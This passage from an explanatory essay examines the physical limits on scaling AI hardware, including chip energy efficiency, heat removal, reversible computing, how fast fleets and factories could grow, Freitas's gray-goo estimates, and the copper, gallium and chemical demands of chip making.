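Lower voltage would help both, but leakage, the current that flows through a transistor even when it is off, limits how far the voltage can usefully drop. The H100's 80 billion transistors would leak about 520 watts if they were an older type. The newer, fin-shaped type cuts this to about a hundredth of a watt, so leakage hardly matters at normal voltages. At very low voltages, circuits run slowly and leak for longer during each operation. In several circuits that researchers have studied, the best voltage is around 0.2 volts. Dropping from 0.7 to 0.2 volts would reduce the energy lost in wires by a factor of 12.

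Ho and colleagues sample across the uncertain values and get a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit FLOP per joule. They assume that energy grows with the square of the precision, so they divide by 16 to get 2.9 × 10¹⁴ for 16-bit arithmetic. The H100 performs 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule, so the central estimate allows a 207-fold improvement. The standard deviation is a factor of five, so limits of 40-fold and 1,000-fold are both quite possible. AI chips have doubled their efficiency about every 2.7 years, and at that pace a 207-fold improvement would take about 21 years.

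Rubin has used up little of this headroom. At 16 bits it does only 1.2 to 1.6 times as many operations per joule as the H100. Its big advantage is in 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic, but even there it is still 120 to 310 times below the estimated limit. Shortening numbers can't keep improving efficiency for long, because there isn't much room below 4 bits. Going from 16 bits to 8 makes Rubin 4.4 times faster, but going from 8 to 4 only doubles its speed, which is less than the square rule predicts.

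The estimate covers only conventional digital chips. It excludes optical links, analog circuits, designs that compute inside the memory, and more exotic ideas such as a chip that uses thermal noise in the calculation. Researchers from MIT and the company Extropic say such a chip could be up to 10,000 times more efficient for some AI tasks, but IO+'s *New computer architecture aims to make AI more energy-efficient* (2026) reports that they have only simulated it.

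### Getting the heat out of a dense chip

Heat removal can also limit a chip, however little energy each operation takes. An H100 releases 700 watts from about 8 square centimetres of silicon, or 86 watts per square centimetre. Smaller switches that use less energy don't necessarily lower that number, since designers pack more of them into the same area and run them faster.

Matt Klusas, commenting on the blog post *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), describes a calculation that Zhirnov and colleagues published in 2003. They imagined switches packed as tightly as physics allows, each using close to the minimum energy per bit. The array would release 5 to 10 megawatts of heat per square centimetre, about a thousand times as much as the same area of the sun's surface. No known coolant could remove heat that fast, so a real chip would have to space its switches out or run them more slowly.

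Stacking chips makes heat even harder to remove, because doubling the width, depth and height of a block of computers gives eight times as much hardware but only four times as much surface for the heat to leave through. This is already a problem in data centres. According to the IEA, the power density of AI servers rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025 and should rise another fourfold by 2027, when one rack the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households.

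Heat removal doesn't limit the size of a fleet, though, because operators can always put the next rack further away. The added distance slows communication. Light travels only 16 centimetres per tick of the H100's clock, so a signal between parts further apart than that takes more than one tick. This delay matters for a single fast machine but hardly at all for a billion separate copies of a model.

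### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies to erasing bits, and a computer doesn't have to erase them. When an ordinary computer adds 2 and 2, it keeps only the 4, which could also have come from 1 and 3. A reversible computer keeps enough information to run each step backward.

*Design of Reversible Computing Systems; Large Logic, Languages, and Circuits* (2023) recounts that Landauer himself found a reversible version of the AND operation, which engineers now call a Toffoli gate. It has three inputs and three outputs. The first two bits pass through unchanged, and the third flips only if both of the others are 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it comes out as the AND of the first two. The gate also outputs those two bits, so no information is lost.

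The leftover bits pile up, and Landauer thought they would fill the memory and make the idea useless. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) describes the solution his colleague Charles Bennett found in 1973. The computer runs the calculation forward, copies the answer, then runs the calculation backward until the leftover bits are gone. This takes about twice as long, and researchers later found ways to trade time against memory.

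Reversible logic also needs a different kind of circuit. In an ordinary chip, the supply slams each wire to full voltage and wastes ½CV² on the way up, where C is the capacitance and V the voltage, no matter how slowly the input arrives. In an adiabatic circuit, the supply voltage ramps up gradually, then ramps down and takes the charge back. Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, gives the loss for a ramp that lasts a time T through a resistance R:

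energy lost = (RC ÷ T) × CV²

Ramping the voltage ten times more slowly wastes a tenth as much energy. Real circuits also lose a fixed amount of energy, plus leakage that grows with the ramp time T, so beyond a certain point, slowing the ramp further wastes more energy.

Switching in today's chips uses about a million times the energy of Landauer's limit. Even that far above the limit, recovering energy at any useful scale depends on reversible logic, which avoids erasing bits. Thornton explains that when an adiabatic circuit erases a bit, it has no path for returning the charge to the supply, so it loses the full CV².

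*A Universal Constraint on Computational Rates in Physical Systems* (Earley, 2022) proves that even a reversible computer must give off heat if it is in thermal contact with its surroundings, and that the minimum heat per operation is proportional to speed. At that minimum, running a reversible chip at half speed halves the heat per operation and quarters its power. Two half-speed chips can therefore do the work of one full-speed chip with half the power, and cutting power tenfold for the same work takes ten times as many chips.

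According to Ho and colleagues, an H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023, and its electricity over five years cost about $3,000. At present prices, it isn't worth buying a second chip to save $1,500 of electricity. It could be worthwhile if chips sold for close to what they cost to make, or where a site cannot get more power at any price. The extra chips would save energy but require more metals, water and factories.

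The circuits have other drawbacks. Most designs carry every signal on two wires, which roughly doubles the number of transistors, and they need several precisely timed supply voltages. Thornton thinks the circuits suit highly repetitive work and are unlikely to become general-purpose processors. This restriction matters less for AI, because its arithmetic is among the most repetitive kinds of computing.

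*Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (DeBenedictis, 2026) reports that about a dozen research programmes have built adiabatic test chips. Many worked as expected, but none grew to a commercially useful size. DeBenedictis mainly blames the power supply. Almost as much power flows into a reversible chip as into an ordinary one, and the supply must store that energy and send it back about a billion times a second. The coils that do this waste too much energy. DeBenedictis proposes superconducting coils, which he thinks could serve cold control chips for quantum computers fairly soon, but a leading AI chip would need hundreds of layers of the superconducting material.

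The company furthest along is Vaire Computing, a London start-up that Earley co-founded. In May 2025 it said early tests suggested it could halve the electricity used by many computations, though nobody outside the company had yet verified this, according to Fortune (2025). Its test chip Ice River, which has the energy-recycling power supply built in, later used about 30 percent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. In September 2026 t3n's *Chips mit recycelter Energie* (2026) still described a promising component that needs further demonstrators. Vaire says it believes all computation will be reversible in 15 years. A 30 percent saving is a 1.4-fold improvement, while conventional chips may still improve roughly a hundredfold or more, so there is little reason yet to plan on reversible computing.

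### Why efficiency does not cap total energy

The 1 TW case comes to about 10²⁵ FLOP per second if its chips reach the optimistic 10¹³ FLOP per joule. The power that this much computation takes, at 8-bit precision, depends enormously on the hardware:

| Hardware | FLOP per joule | Power for 10²⁵ FLOP per second |
|---|---|---|
| Working fleet today | 10¹² | 10 TW |
| Rubin site at its rated speed | 7 × 10¹² | 1.4 TW |
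| Conventional transistors at their estimated limit | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 8 GW |
| Forethought's estimate from Landauer's limit | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 0.3 MW |

At the efficiency limit of conventional transistors, 10 billion brain equivalents would use less than a sixth of the energy that data centres used in 2025. But energy use would stay that low only if people didn't want more computation as it became cheaper.

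But data centres used 17 percent more electricity in 2025, and AI-focused ones used 50 percent more, despite the tenfold fall in energy per AI task. Taken at face value, the 50 percent rise means that AI did about 15 times as much work that year, measured in tasks of the old kind. According to the IEA, model providers reported three times as many active users, so AI would have done about five times as much work per user. This inference is rough because AI-focused data centres also train models and the mix of tasks keeps changing.

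Economists call it a rebound when people respond to an efficiency gain by using more, which offsets part of the expected saving. Suppose efficiency improves by a factor g, the cost of computing falls by the same factor, and use then grows by g^ε, where ε measures how strongly people respond to price. Energy use is then multiplied by g^(ε−1). If ε is 0.5, a hundredfold improvement still reduces energy use tenfold. If ε is 1, the rebound cancels the entire saving, and if ε is above 1, better chips increase total energy use. Over the long run, ε for computing seems to have been 1 or more. The doubling times that Ho and colleagues cite imply that FLOP per joule has grown by a factor of more than 10¹³ since 1946, yet computers use more electricity than ever.

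That history doesn't prove that efficiency caused the growth, because computers also became cheaper to make and far more useful, which would have raised demand anyway. The formula assumes that the whole cost of computing falls along with its energy use, but electricity was only about a tenth of the hardware's price in the H100 example. A chip that used a tenth of the power at the same price would cut the combined cost of chip and electricity by about 8 percent, which is too little to make people use ten times as much computing. Better software also lowers the hardware bill, so it can produce a much larger rebound than better transistors alone.

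Demand for individual uses of AI also reaches a limit. If AI answered all the world's conventional internet searches with simple text, it would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1 percent of data-centre electricity, according to the IEA. Once demand for text answers stops growing, making them more efficient saves energy, unless people move on to uses that need more energy, as they recently have. The extra energy demand from AI-driven economic growth also looks modest. The agency estimates that this growth could raise world energy demand by 1 to 4 percent in 2035, while known uses of AI could save about 3 percent of final energy consumption if companies overcame the barriers to adopting them.

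None of these figures shows how much electricity AI would have used if its efficiency had not improved, so they can't be used to calculate the size of the rebound. They are consistent with a partial rebound combined with a surge in demand that had other causes.

A full rebound is easiest to explain where power is scarce. A developer with a 100-megawatt grid connection will fill it with whatever chips earn the most, so better chips raise output but leave power use unchanged. NVIDIA markets its racks this way, promising up to ten times as many tokens from the same power. Despite the surge in AI use, the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) keeps its outlook for 2030 close to the previous year's because of supply-chain bottlenecks. While such shortages last, total power use depends mostly on how fast companies can add chips and electricity.

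Better chips also make it harder to identify a use for a 1,000 TW fleet. If its chips reached the estimated limit of conventional transistors, the fleet would do about 170,000 times as much computation as a 1 TW fleet of Rubin chips running at their rated speed.

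## Step 3: How fast the hardware can be built

A fleet that keeps doubling soon closes in on almost any ceiling, so its growth rate matters more than how high the ceiling is. If a fleet draws P₀ watts now and doubles every D years, the time it takes to reach P watts is

time = D × log₂(P ÷ P₀)

The logarithm is the number of doublings. Data centres drew an average of 55 GW in 2025, so the 1 TW case requires 4.2 doublings and the 1,000 TW case requires 14.2.

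| Growth | Doubling time | Years to 1 TW | Years to 1,000 TW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 percent a year (all data centres in 2025) | 4.4 years | 18 | 62 |
| 50 percent a year (AI-focused data centres in 2025) | 1.7 years | 7 | 24 |
| 100 percent a year | 1 year | 4 | 14 |

If the true ceiling were 10,000 TW instead of 1,000 TW, a fleet that doubles every year would take only about three more years to reach it, because a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings. By contrast, shortening the doubling time from 4.4 years to one year would let the fleet reach 1,000 TW 48 years sooner.

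Steady percentage growth gets harder to sustain because each doubling means adding as much capacity as already exists. Data centres' average power rose by about 8 GW in 2025. At 1 TW, growth of 17 percent would mean adding 170 GW a year. A fleet that doubled every year would add 500 TW in the year it reached 1,000 TW, and that addition would be about 25 times the rate at which people now use primary energy.

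### What slows construction now

The IEA's projection of 1,000 TWh in 2030 implies growth of nearly 16 percent a year, slightly slower than in 2025. Bottlenecks, mainly in advanced chip packaging, memory chips and power equipment, lower the projection, and the agency expects them to last for years, according to Asianet Newsable.

Grid connections are the most visible problem. By February 2025, the Texas grid operator had requests to connect 99 GW of new load, 41 GW of it from data centres, to a system whose record peak demand was 85.5 GW. Northern Virginia had contracts for data centres drawing 40 GW, about eight times what its existing ones use. Lovins (2025) reports these figures in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* and expects developers to abandon many of the projects.

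Some developers plan to avoid the wait by building gas plants on their own sites, but they also have to wait for gas turbines. In May 2025, Lovins wrote that turbine manufacturers were sold out for more than six years. In six years, a fleet that grows by 17 percent a year becomes 2.6 times as large, while one that doubles every year becomes 64 times as large. The fleet that doubles every year would therefore need another source of power. The turbine shortage limits gas power more than it limits the total electricity supply, since Lovins expected solar, wind and storage to provide 95 percent of the generating capacity added worldwide in 2025.

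Every large data centre needs transformers, which change the voltage between the power lines and the building. In April 2026 the IEA reported that supplies of transformers, gas turbines and advanced chips had tightened over the past year, according to Rigzone's *Data Center Electricity Use Surges*. Many on-site gas projects were still at an early stage. The power demand of AI computers swings quickly, and gas plants can't easily follow it without batteries. Data-centre operators have signed conditional deals for 45 GW of small nuclear reactors, up from 25 GW at the end of 2024.

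Advanced packaging joins processors and memory chips into one module, so a shortage of either memory or packaging leaves finished processors waiting. Further up the supply chain, lithography machines print circuit patterns on silicon. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines needed for the finest patterns. A commenter on Binder (2026), *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, expected that it would be hard to build many more of these machines quickly, while factories for chips with larger features could expand much faster.

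The physical limits on building hardware are how long materials take to process, how much energy goes into making equipment, and how much metal there is to mine. The shortages above are not physical limits. More factories would relieve the shortages of turbines, transformers, packaging and memory, and grid connections need permits, lines and power plants. Extra spending would probably take longest to increase the supply of lithography machines, because they depend on a long chain of specialised suppliers. According to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), building a factory in China usually takes 10 to 12 months, or 6 to 9 at the fastest, and in most Western countries it takes two years or more.

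Cost also rules out the fastest path for today's economy. The IEA expects another $4 trillion of investment linked to data centres by 2030, and capacity should grow by about 120 GW over the same period. That is roughly $33 billion per gigawatt, including energy equipment. A 1 TW fleet needs about 2 TW of capacity, so its last doubling would add about 1 TW and cost around $33 trillion at that price. At present growth rates, a doubling takes about four years, so the spending would be about $8 trillion a year, compared with the $565 billion that investors spent in 2025. With a one-year doubling time, the full $33 trillion would be spent in a single year, which is more than a quarter of the world's economic output. Mass production could lower the price, but shortages raise it.

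### Forecasts that failed

In 1999, the US coal industry claimed that information technology would need half the country's electricity by 2020, and that a strong economy therefore required many more coal-fired power stations. Top officials believed claims like this one. According to Lovins, companies built hundreds of power plants that nobody needed, and investors lost money. US data centres used about 4.5 percent of the country's electricity in 2024. Computers in homes and offices add to that, but the total is still far below half.

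Lovins thinks forecasters are making the same mistake again. He argues that they extrapolate from a few places with extraordinary growth, such as Northern Virginia, and that nobody can predict demand for AI services or how much electricity each will use. New data centres accounted for only about 5 percent of the growth in world electricity use in 2024.

Sceptical forecasts can also be wrong. Lovins thought data centres could plausibly account for about a quarter of the growth in US electricity use over the rest of the decade, but in 2025 they accounted for half. One year isn't enough to judge a five-year forecast, but the 2025 figure does show that growth in data centres' electricity use had become visible in national statistics. Lovins had said it was scarcely visible when he wrote.

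Recent projections still differ widely. Lovins cites a projection by the consultancy McKinsey that data-centre demand will rise by 441 percent between 2023 and 2030. The IEA projects 114 GW in 2030, a rise of 178 percent from the 2023 average of 41 GW. An error as large as the gap between these projections, about a factor of two in 2030 demand, would move the date of the 1 TW case by about four years at 17 percent growth. An error as large as the coal industry's could move it by 15 years.

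### Factories that build factories

These forecasts all assume that people build the data centres. If AI systems and robots built them instead, the workforce could grow along with the factories, which would change the limits on growth.

Davidson and Hadshar describe this possibility in *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025) and expect three stages. First, AI systems direct human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and the robots and factories together could copy themselves about once a year using present physical technology. Finally, machines that build things at the scale of molecules could copy themselves in days or weeks. This last estimate is much more speculative than the one-year figure because it rests on past improvements in manufacturing and on how fast living things reproduce.

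Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, calculated the one-year figure in more detail. He used US government tables that record what each of 398 industries buys from the others, and added how much equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out. On the fastest steady path, every industry grows at the same rate g, and total output x has to cover three uses:

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

A stands for the inputs that production uses up, D for the replacement of worn-out equipment, and K for the equipment and buildings that each unit of output requires. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the largest possible g.

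Suppose there is only one product, and making a tonne of it a year uses up 0.5 tonnes of material, wears out 0.1 tonnes of machinery, and needs 0.5 tonnes of machinery in place. That leaves 0.4 tonnes a year for new machinery, so the stock of machinery grows at 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8 per year and doubles in about ten months. Binder's tables give nearly the same rate, 0.79 per year, if factories run as hard as they could in an emergency and nothing is lost to delays or worsening ores.

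Robots and computers add little to the cost. At $30 an hour, a $30,000 robot working around the clock does $260,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in six weeks. One server with eight AI chips replaces more than a hundred workers, based on Carlsmith's central estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much, the economy would double in just over two years with factories running as they do now.

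After allowing for construction delays and more expensive mining, Binder gets these doubling times:

| How hard factories run | All output reinvested | Some output consumed |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency level | 1.2 years | 2.2 years |
| Every hour of the week | 9 months | 1.2 years |

The result assumes that machines can do every job and that technology does not otherwise improve. Trammell and Korinek, economists at Stanford and the University of Virginia, also conclude that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically, even if machines did no research.

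Jones and Tonetti argue in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) that growth would be less explosive because "weak links", tasks that machines do not speed up, hold back everything that depends on them. Binder replies in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. That would be more than enough for the 1 TW case. A 1,000 TW fleet would use about 300 times today's electricity, so the one task in 20 could hold up construction unless machines learned to do it in the meantime.

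Output of single products has grown this fast before. According to Denain and Rivière, US output of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year during the Second World War, and output of synthetic rubber more than fourfold. Governments achieved this by converting car factories and moving workers from other industries. A whole economy has no other industries to take from, so the wartime figures are weak evidence for Binder's rate.

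Robot production also starts from almost nothing, with about 16,000 humanoid robots built in 2025. Each robot needs precise gears at its joints, and the world now makes enough of them for about 500,000 robots a year. Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, manufacturers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million robots a year by the end of 2030, and perhaps 5 to 10 million. They assume that people still run the factories. Billions of people do physical work, so even the higher figure would be only the beginning of the robot stage.

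### Mining, construction and energy payback

As miners use up the best ores, they need more equipment for each tonne of metal. Binder estimates that copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines would need two to three times as much equipment per tonne after several doublings of the economy. Because mining is only about 1 percent of output, this lowers the growth rate by 0.02 per year. Oil is a bigger problem, since building an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil. Binder doubts his extrapolation for copper once the economy is ten times its present size, so we can't use it to conclude that there is enough metal for the 1,000 TW case.

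Construction delays matter more when growth is fast. Steel that sits in an unfinished factory for a time τ could have become e^(gτ) times as much equipment elsewhere, where g is the growth rate. At a growth rate of 0.8 per year, a two-year wait makes this factor about five. Binder assumes an average wait of six months for buildings, which fits a construction time of one year because materials arrive throughout the project. One year is typical for a Chinese factory and about half the time a Western one takes. He thinks robots working day and night could finish in three to six months.

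Energy sets a stricter limit. A power source's energy payback time, T, is how long it takes to produce the energy used to make it. Even if all its output goes into building more of the same source, capacity can't grow faster than 1/T per year, so it takes at least 0.69T to double. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4*, Binder finds that the solar power sector would have an energy payback time of 1.6 years, counting all direct and indirect inputs. An economy running on solar electricity would then take about 17 months to double, compared with 7 months for one running on fossil fuels under the same assumptions.

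Better designs could change this. Today's panels are heavy because they have to survive outdoors for decades. Binder sketches a system with thin panels that last one year, plus batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines. It would generate the energy used to build it in about ten days and could double in size in 16 days, even after counting the factories and some delays. The design relies on adjacent factories and on perovskite tandem cells, a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale. The estimate is a limit for the energy system alone, and Binder thinks complex machinery such as robots and chips might well grow more slowly.

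A large AI fleet would slow its own expansion, because electricity used to run chips can't be used to smelt aluminium for new solar panels. If the chips used half of the power system's output, the system's maximum growth rate would fall by half.

Chips may be the hardest part to speed up. Binder points out that they make up a small share of the equipment in an automated economy, so builders could allow for long lead times by building more chip factories early. The commenter he was answering doubted that more money could speed up such a complex industry, and suggested the shortage might appear only after the fourth doubling. Binder conceded that his tables could miss such a bottleneck within a larger sector. The objection is stronger for an AI fleet than for the economy as a whole, because the fleet consists of chips and needs about four doublings to reach 1 TW.

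The economy would also need time to shift toward building factories, because most of what it makes today can't be used for that. Binder estimates that once AI could do human cognitive work, electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. His model covers the United States, but if the whole world kept the same pace, supply would reach about 13 TW after six years, and the 1 TW fleet would need less than a tenth of it. Reaching 1,000 TW would take just over six more doublings. If each took one to two years and all the electricity went to AI, the whole build-out would take roughly 12 to 19 years.

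A forum user who reposted Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a podcast interview with Binder, wrote that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That is a fair description, because the tables show how quickly factories could multiply if their owners put nearly everything into expansion, not whether anyone would want to do that.

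### Machines that copy themselves

The idea behind Forethought's third stage is much older. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) was the first systematic attempt to calculate how fast tiny self-copying robots could consume the living world, a scenario known as "gray goo". Freitas imagined robots that would break down plants and animals for carbon and energy. Each would have at least 70 million atoms and weigh about as much as the smallest living cells. If each robot copied itself in 100 seconds and nothing slowed the process, the descendants of a single robot would convert the biosphere into more robots in about two hours.

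Freitas then looked at three obstacles that could slow the robots, none of which would reliably stop a fast attack. Robots carried by the wind would need about a month to cover the Earth from one place, but only 40 minutes from a million evenly spaced sites. Sulphur is scarce in living things and in rock, and waiting for it could make copying up to 41 times slower. Regrowth would replace some of the biomass the robots consumed, so over the long run they would have to remove between 0.4 and 10 percent of the world's biomass each year to outpace it.

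Heat is a stronger limit. Freitas assumed that making a kilogram of robots releases about 100 megajoules. Once the robots reach the heat output that a chosen temperature limit allows, they can't convert material any faster, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. Freitas calculated that they would need about 20 months to finish if they warmed the Earth by no more than about 4 °C. During the last doubling they would release around 10,000 TW of heat, ten times as much as the larger AI fleet. His temperature formula left out the greenhouse effect, which would increase the warming.

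He concluded that people could detect such robots early and deploy defences in time. He also thought robots this capable were very unlikely to arise by accident.

Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, called the 20-month scenario absurd, because the robots would limit warming to 4 °C only to avoid detection, and people would notice the loss of whole cities anyway. In a hotter scenario, Freitas let the Earth's average temperature reach 27 °C, and the heat-limited phase took seven months. The two times aren't directly comparable, because the seven months include all the slowed doublings and the 20 months include only the last one. Counting all of them would extend the 20 months to more than three years.

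Finney also objects to the paper's assumption about efficiency. The time needed is proportional to the heat released per kilogram, and plants already achieve 38 megajoules per kilogram of carbon. At 10 megajoules, the time would fall from seven months to about three weeks. Freitas cites a theoretical estimate of 0.1 megajoules, though he knew of no design that could achieve it. Another of Finney's complaints is that the attackers in the paper are primitive, while the defenders are advanced enough to inspect every plant and animal cell on Earth.

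In *New paper on Grey Goo problem*, McCluskey (2000) pointed out that robots can kill living things without fully converting them. They might turn a tenth of the material they reach into copies and store the rest for later, which would let destruction spread about ten times faster than in the heat calculation. He thought the estimate should use the least energy needed to disable living matter. Like Finney, he doubted that early detection would be enough, since people fail to stop some wildfires that they detect early.

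These criticisms don't invalidate Freitas's method, but they make his figure of 20 months a poor guide to how much warning people would have. The energy per kilogram alone is uncertain by a factor of a thousand.

His limit also applies differently to AI hardware. The robots' heat comes from making copies, so they can stay cooler by copying more slowly. Computers release most of their heat while running. Lovins estimates that making AI equipment takes perhaps an eighth as much energy as running it, so building a fleet more slowly would delay most of its heat without reducing it. Freitas also ruled out robots consuming ordinary rock, because it contains too little usable energy to power them. Solar-powered factories wouldn't need energy from the rock, so they could mine it for metal and silicon.

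## Step 4: What the hardware is made of and what making it damages

Concrete, steel, copper and aluminium make up nearly all of a data centre's weight. The chips weigh very little, but making them requires scarce metals and harsh chemicals. Mining and manufacturing cause damage before anyone switches the computers on, in addition to any harm the electricity and waste heat cause later.

### What goes into a gigawatt

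Copper carries current through the building in cables and thick bars, and carries heat away in pipes and heat exchangers. Aluminium forms server racks, casings and cooling plates. Processors and memory are built on very pure silicon, and some newer power converters use gallium, a metal whose compounds switch current with little loss. Rare earths, a group of chemically similar metals, are used in strong magnets for fans and hard drives. Chip factories also use helium, mainly to cool silicon wafers during processing. A single AI chip contains at least 20 minerals, according to Latitude Media.

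In *Energy and AI*, the IEA estimates that the data centres built in 2030 could need 512,000 tonnes of copper and 75,000 tonnes of silicon, but says it lacks the detailed component data needed for a precise assessment. It gives no figures per gigawatt. At the time, the agency expected capacity to double in about five years, which suggests roughly 25 GW of new capacity in 2030. Each of those gigawatts would take about 20,000 tonnes of copper and 3,000 tonnes of silicon. If builders added 35 GW with the same tonnage, both figures would be almost 30 percent lower.

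The IEA gives no estimate for steel or concrete, but neither is likely to run short. The world makes about 1.9 billion tonnes of steel a year. The 1 TW case needs about 2 TW of data-centre capacity, and building that would use a full year's steel output only if each kilowatt needed nearly a tonne. A rack of AI servers that draws around 130 kilowatts weighs about 1.4 tonnes, so the figure must be far lower, even including the building. The margin is wider for concrete, because the world pours about 30 billion tonnes a year.

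The IEA compares the demand from 2030's construction with total world demand in 2024. Building 2 TW of capacity would take about 80 times as much material as that one year of construction. How much of it the fleet needs in any one year depends on its growth rate:

| Material | Data centres built in 2030, share of 2024 world demand (IEA) | 1 TW case, in years of 2024 demand | Yearly share at 1 TW and 17 percent growth | Share in the final year if the fleet doubles every year |
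|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | up to 2% | 1.6 | 27% | 80% |
| Silicon | up to 2% | 1.6 | 27% | 80% |
| Rare earths | over 3% | 2.4 | 41% | 120% |
| Gallium | up to 11% | 9 | 150% | 440% |

Gallium would run short first. At 17 percent growth, a 1 TW fleet would need 1.5 times as much gallium each year as the world used in 2024. These figures cover only new buildings. IT equipment can become obsolete after four to six years, so operators of a finished 2 TW fleet would also have to replace about 400 GW of it each year. If all the gallium is in the replaced parts, replacement alone would require almost twice the 2024 world demand each year.

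### Why shortages show up as prices first

Production is the amount that mines deliver in a year. Reserves are the part of known deposits that companies could mine at a profit with present methods and prices. Resources also include deposits that are too poor or too remote to be worth mining now, and often those that geologists expect to find. World copper reserves are close to a billion tonnes, and the data centres in the 1 TW case need about 40 million tonnes. There is therefore enough copper in the ground for the smaller fleet, but mines may not be able to deliver it fast enough.

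When buyers want more than the mines produce, the price rises. Some buyers then wait, use less or switch to another material, and mining companies start work on poorer deposits. New mines often take more than a decade to open, so high prices can last for years. Aluminium, copper and tin became about a third more expensive between January 2025 and April 2026, and copper reached record prices, according to the IEA's 2026 outlook for critical minerals. Existing and announced copper mines would still fall 25 percent short of what the world needs from them in 2035. The gap was about 30 percent in the previous year's outlook, but it narrowed as new projects advanced, mainly in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Zambia. The world would have to cover the remaining gap by mining more, recycling more or using less, so the figure doesn't mean that a quarter of buyers will go without.

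Gallium supply responds less to high prices, because companies mainly recover the metal as a by-product of aluminium and zinc production, and an aluminium producer won't double its output to sell a little more gallium. China refines 95 percent of the supply, according to the IEA, and has restricted exports. Gallium now costs about five times as much in Europe as in China, so the present shortage has little to do with how much gallium is in the ground.

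Supplies can also fail because of shortages of materials that never enter a data centre. In 2026 the closure of the Strait of Hormuz disrupted shipments of helium, aluminium and sulphur. Refiners need sulphuric acid to process copper, rare earths and several other metals. The IEA found that acid became a larger cost than energy for some of these minerals.

### Substitutes and scrap

Gallium tops the table, but it is a weak constraint because engineers have a substitute and supply could grow. Silicon power converters did the same job before gallium ones and still work, though they waste more energy. Most aluminium refineries discard the gallium in their ore, and they could recover much more if buyers outside China guaranteed them a price. The IEA notes that markets this small usually need far less investment than the big metals, and that a few good projects can make a large difference.

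Copper is harder to avoid, so it is the more likely limit once builders can choose other materials. Aluminium can replace it in many cables and power bars, where the conductor has to be thicker but weighs only about half as much. Aluminium is less suitable inside densely packed equipment, which has no room for thicker conductors. Data centres would also have to compete for copper with everyone else building electrical equipment. The IEA expects annual world copper demand to grow by about 7 million tonnes by 2040, more than for any other critical mineral it tracks. A 1 TW fleet growing at 17 percent a year would need about another 7 million tonnes every year.

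Recycling helps least when a fleet grows fast. If equipment lasts L years and construction doubles every D years, the equipment leaving service contains this share of the material that builders are putting in:

share = 2^(−L/D)

If servers last five years and construction doubles every 4.4 years, old servers could supply 45 percent of the material for new ones. That share falls to 3 percent if construction doubles every year. Transformers typically last 30 years, so their scrap would cover about 1 percent of new demand even at the slower pace. These percentages would hold only if recyclers recovered everything. Recycling now supplies about 10 percent of the main energy minerals, and the IEA thinks the share could approach 20 percent by 2040. Nearly all the material for a fleet that keeps doubling therefore has to be mined, although scrap could largely meet the fleet's needs if it stopped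 growing.

### What mining damages

A typical copper ore contains about 0.6 percent metal, so a tonne of copper leaves more than 160 tonnes of finely ground waste, called tailings. At that grade, the copper for the 1 TW case would produce nearly 7 billion tonnes of tailings, and miners often have to remove even more rock to reach the ore. They mix tailings with water and store them behind dams. Metals and acid can leak into rivers for decades after a mine closes, and dams can collapse. One at an iron mine in Brumadinho, Brazil, killed about 270 people when it failed in 2019.

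Ores are also getting poorer. BEST Magazine's account of the IEA's 2025 minerals outlook lists falling grades, rising project costs and a sharp slowdown in new discoveries as reasons for the gap in copper supply. Halving the grade doubles the rock a mine must dig, crush and store for each tonne of metal. Crushing and grinding take around 20 kilowatt-hours per tonne of ore, or about 130 TWh for the copper in the 1 TW case. The fleet would use that much electricity in less than six days. Falling grades therefore do more harm through the land and water the extra rock requires than through the energy needed to grind it.

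Mines cover roughly 100,000 square kilometres, less than 0.1 percent of the world's land, but roads, settlements and polluted rivers spread their effects much further, especially in tropical forests. Mining can also harm people directly. Some of the batteries that back up data centres contain cobalt, most of which comes from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes human rights concerns about mining there. Building the 1 TW case would add less than two years' worth of present copper demand, spread over the construction period. Mining that copper could ruin particular valleys and watersheds, but it wouldn't come close to multiplying mining's total effect on the biosphere by ten.

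### What chip factories release

Chip making releases some substances that spread across the planet and persist for a very long time. Factories use fluorine-containing gases to carve circuits and clean equipment. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* lists hydrogen fluoride, nitrogen trifluoride and perfluorocarbons (PFCs) among the chemicals involved. Hydrogen fluoride is a toxic, corrosive gas that mainly threatens workers and people nearby. A kilogram of nitrogen trifluoride warms the planet about 17,000 times as much as a kilogram of carbon dioxide over a century. The simplest PFC stays in the air for about 50,000 years.

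Factories can destroy most of these gases by passing their exhaust through burners or plasma, so emissions depend heavily on whether they install the equipment and keep it running. PFAS, a family of thousands of carbon-fluorine compounds, are harder to control. Chip makers use them in light-sensitive coatings, seals, coolants and pump oils. Some pass through ordinary wastewater treatment, and hardly anything in nature breaks down the most stable ones. Like the PFCs, they persist because carbon-fluorine bonds are among the strongest in chemistry.

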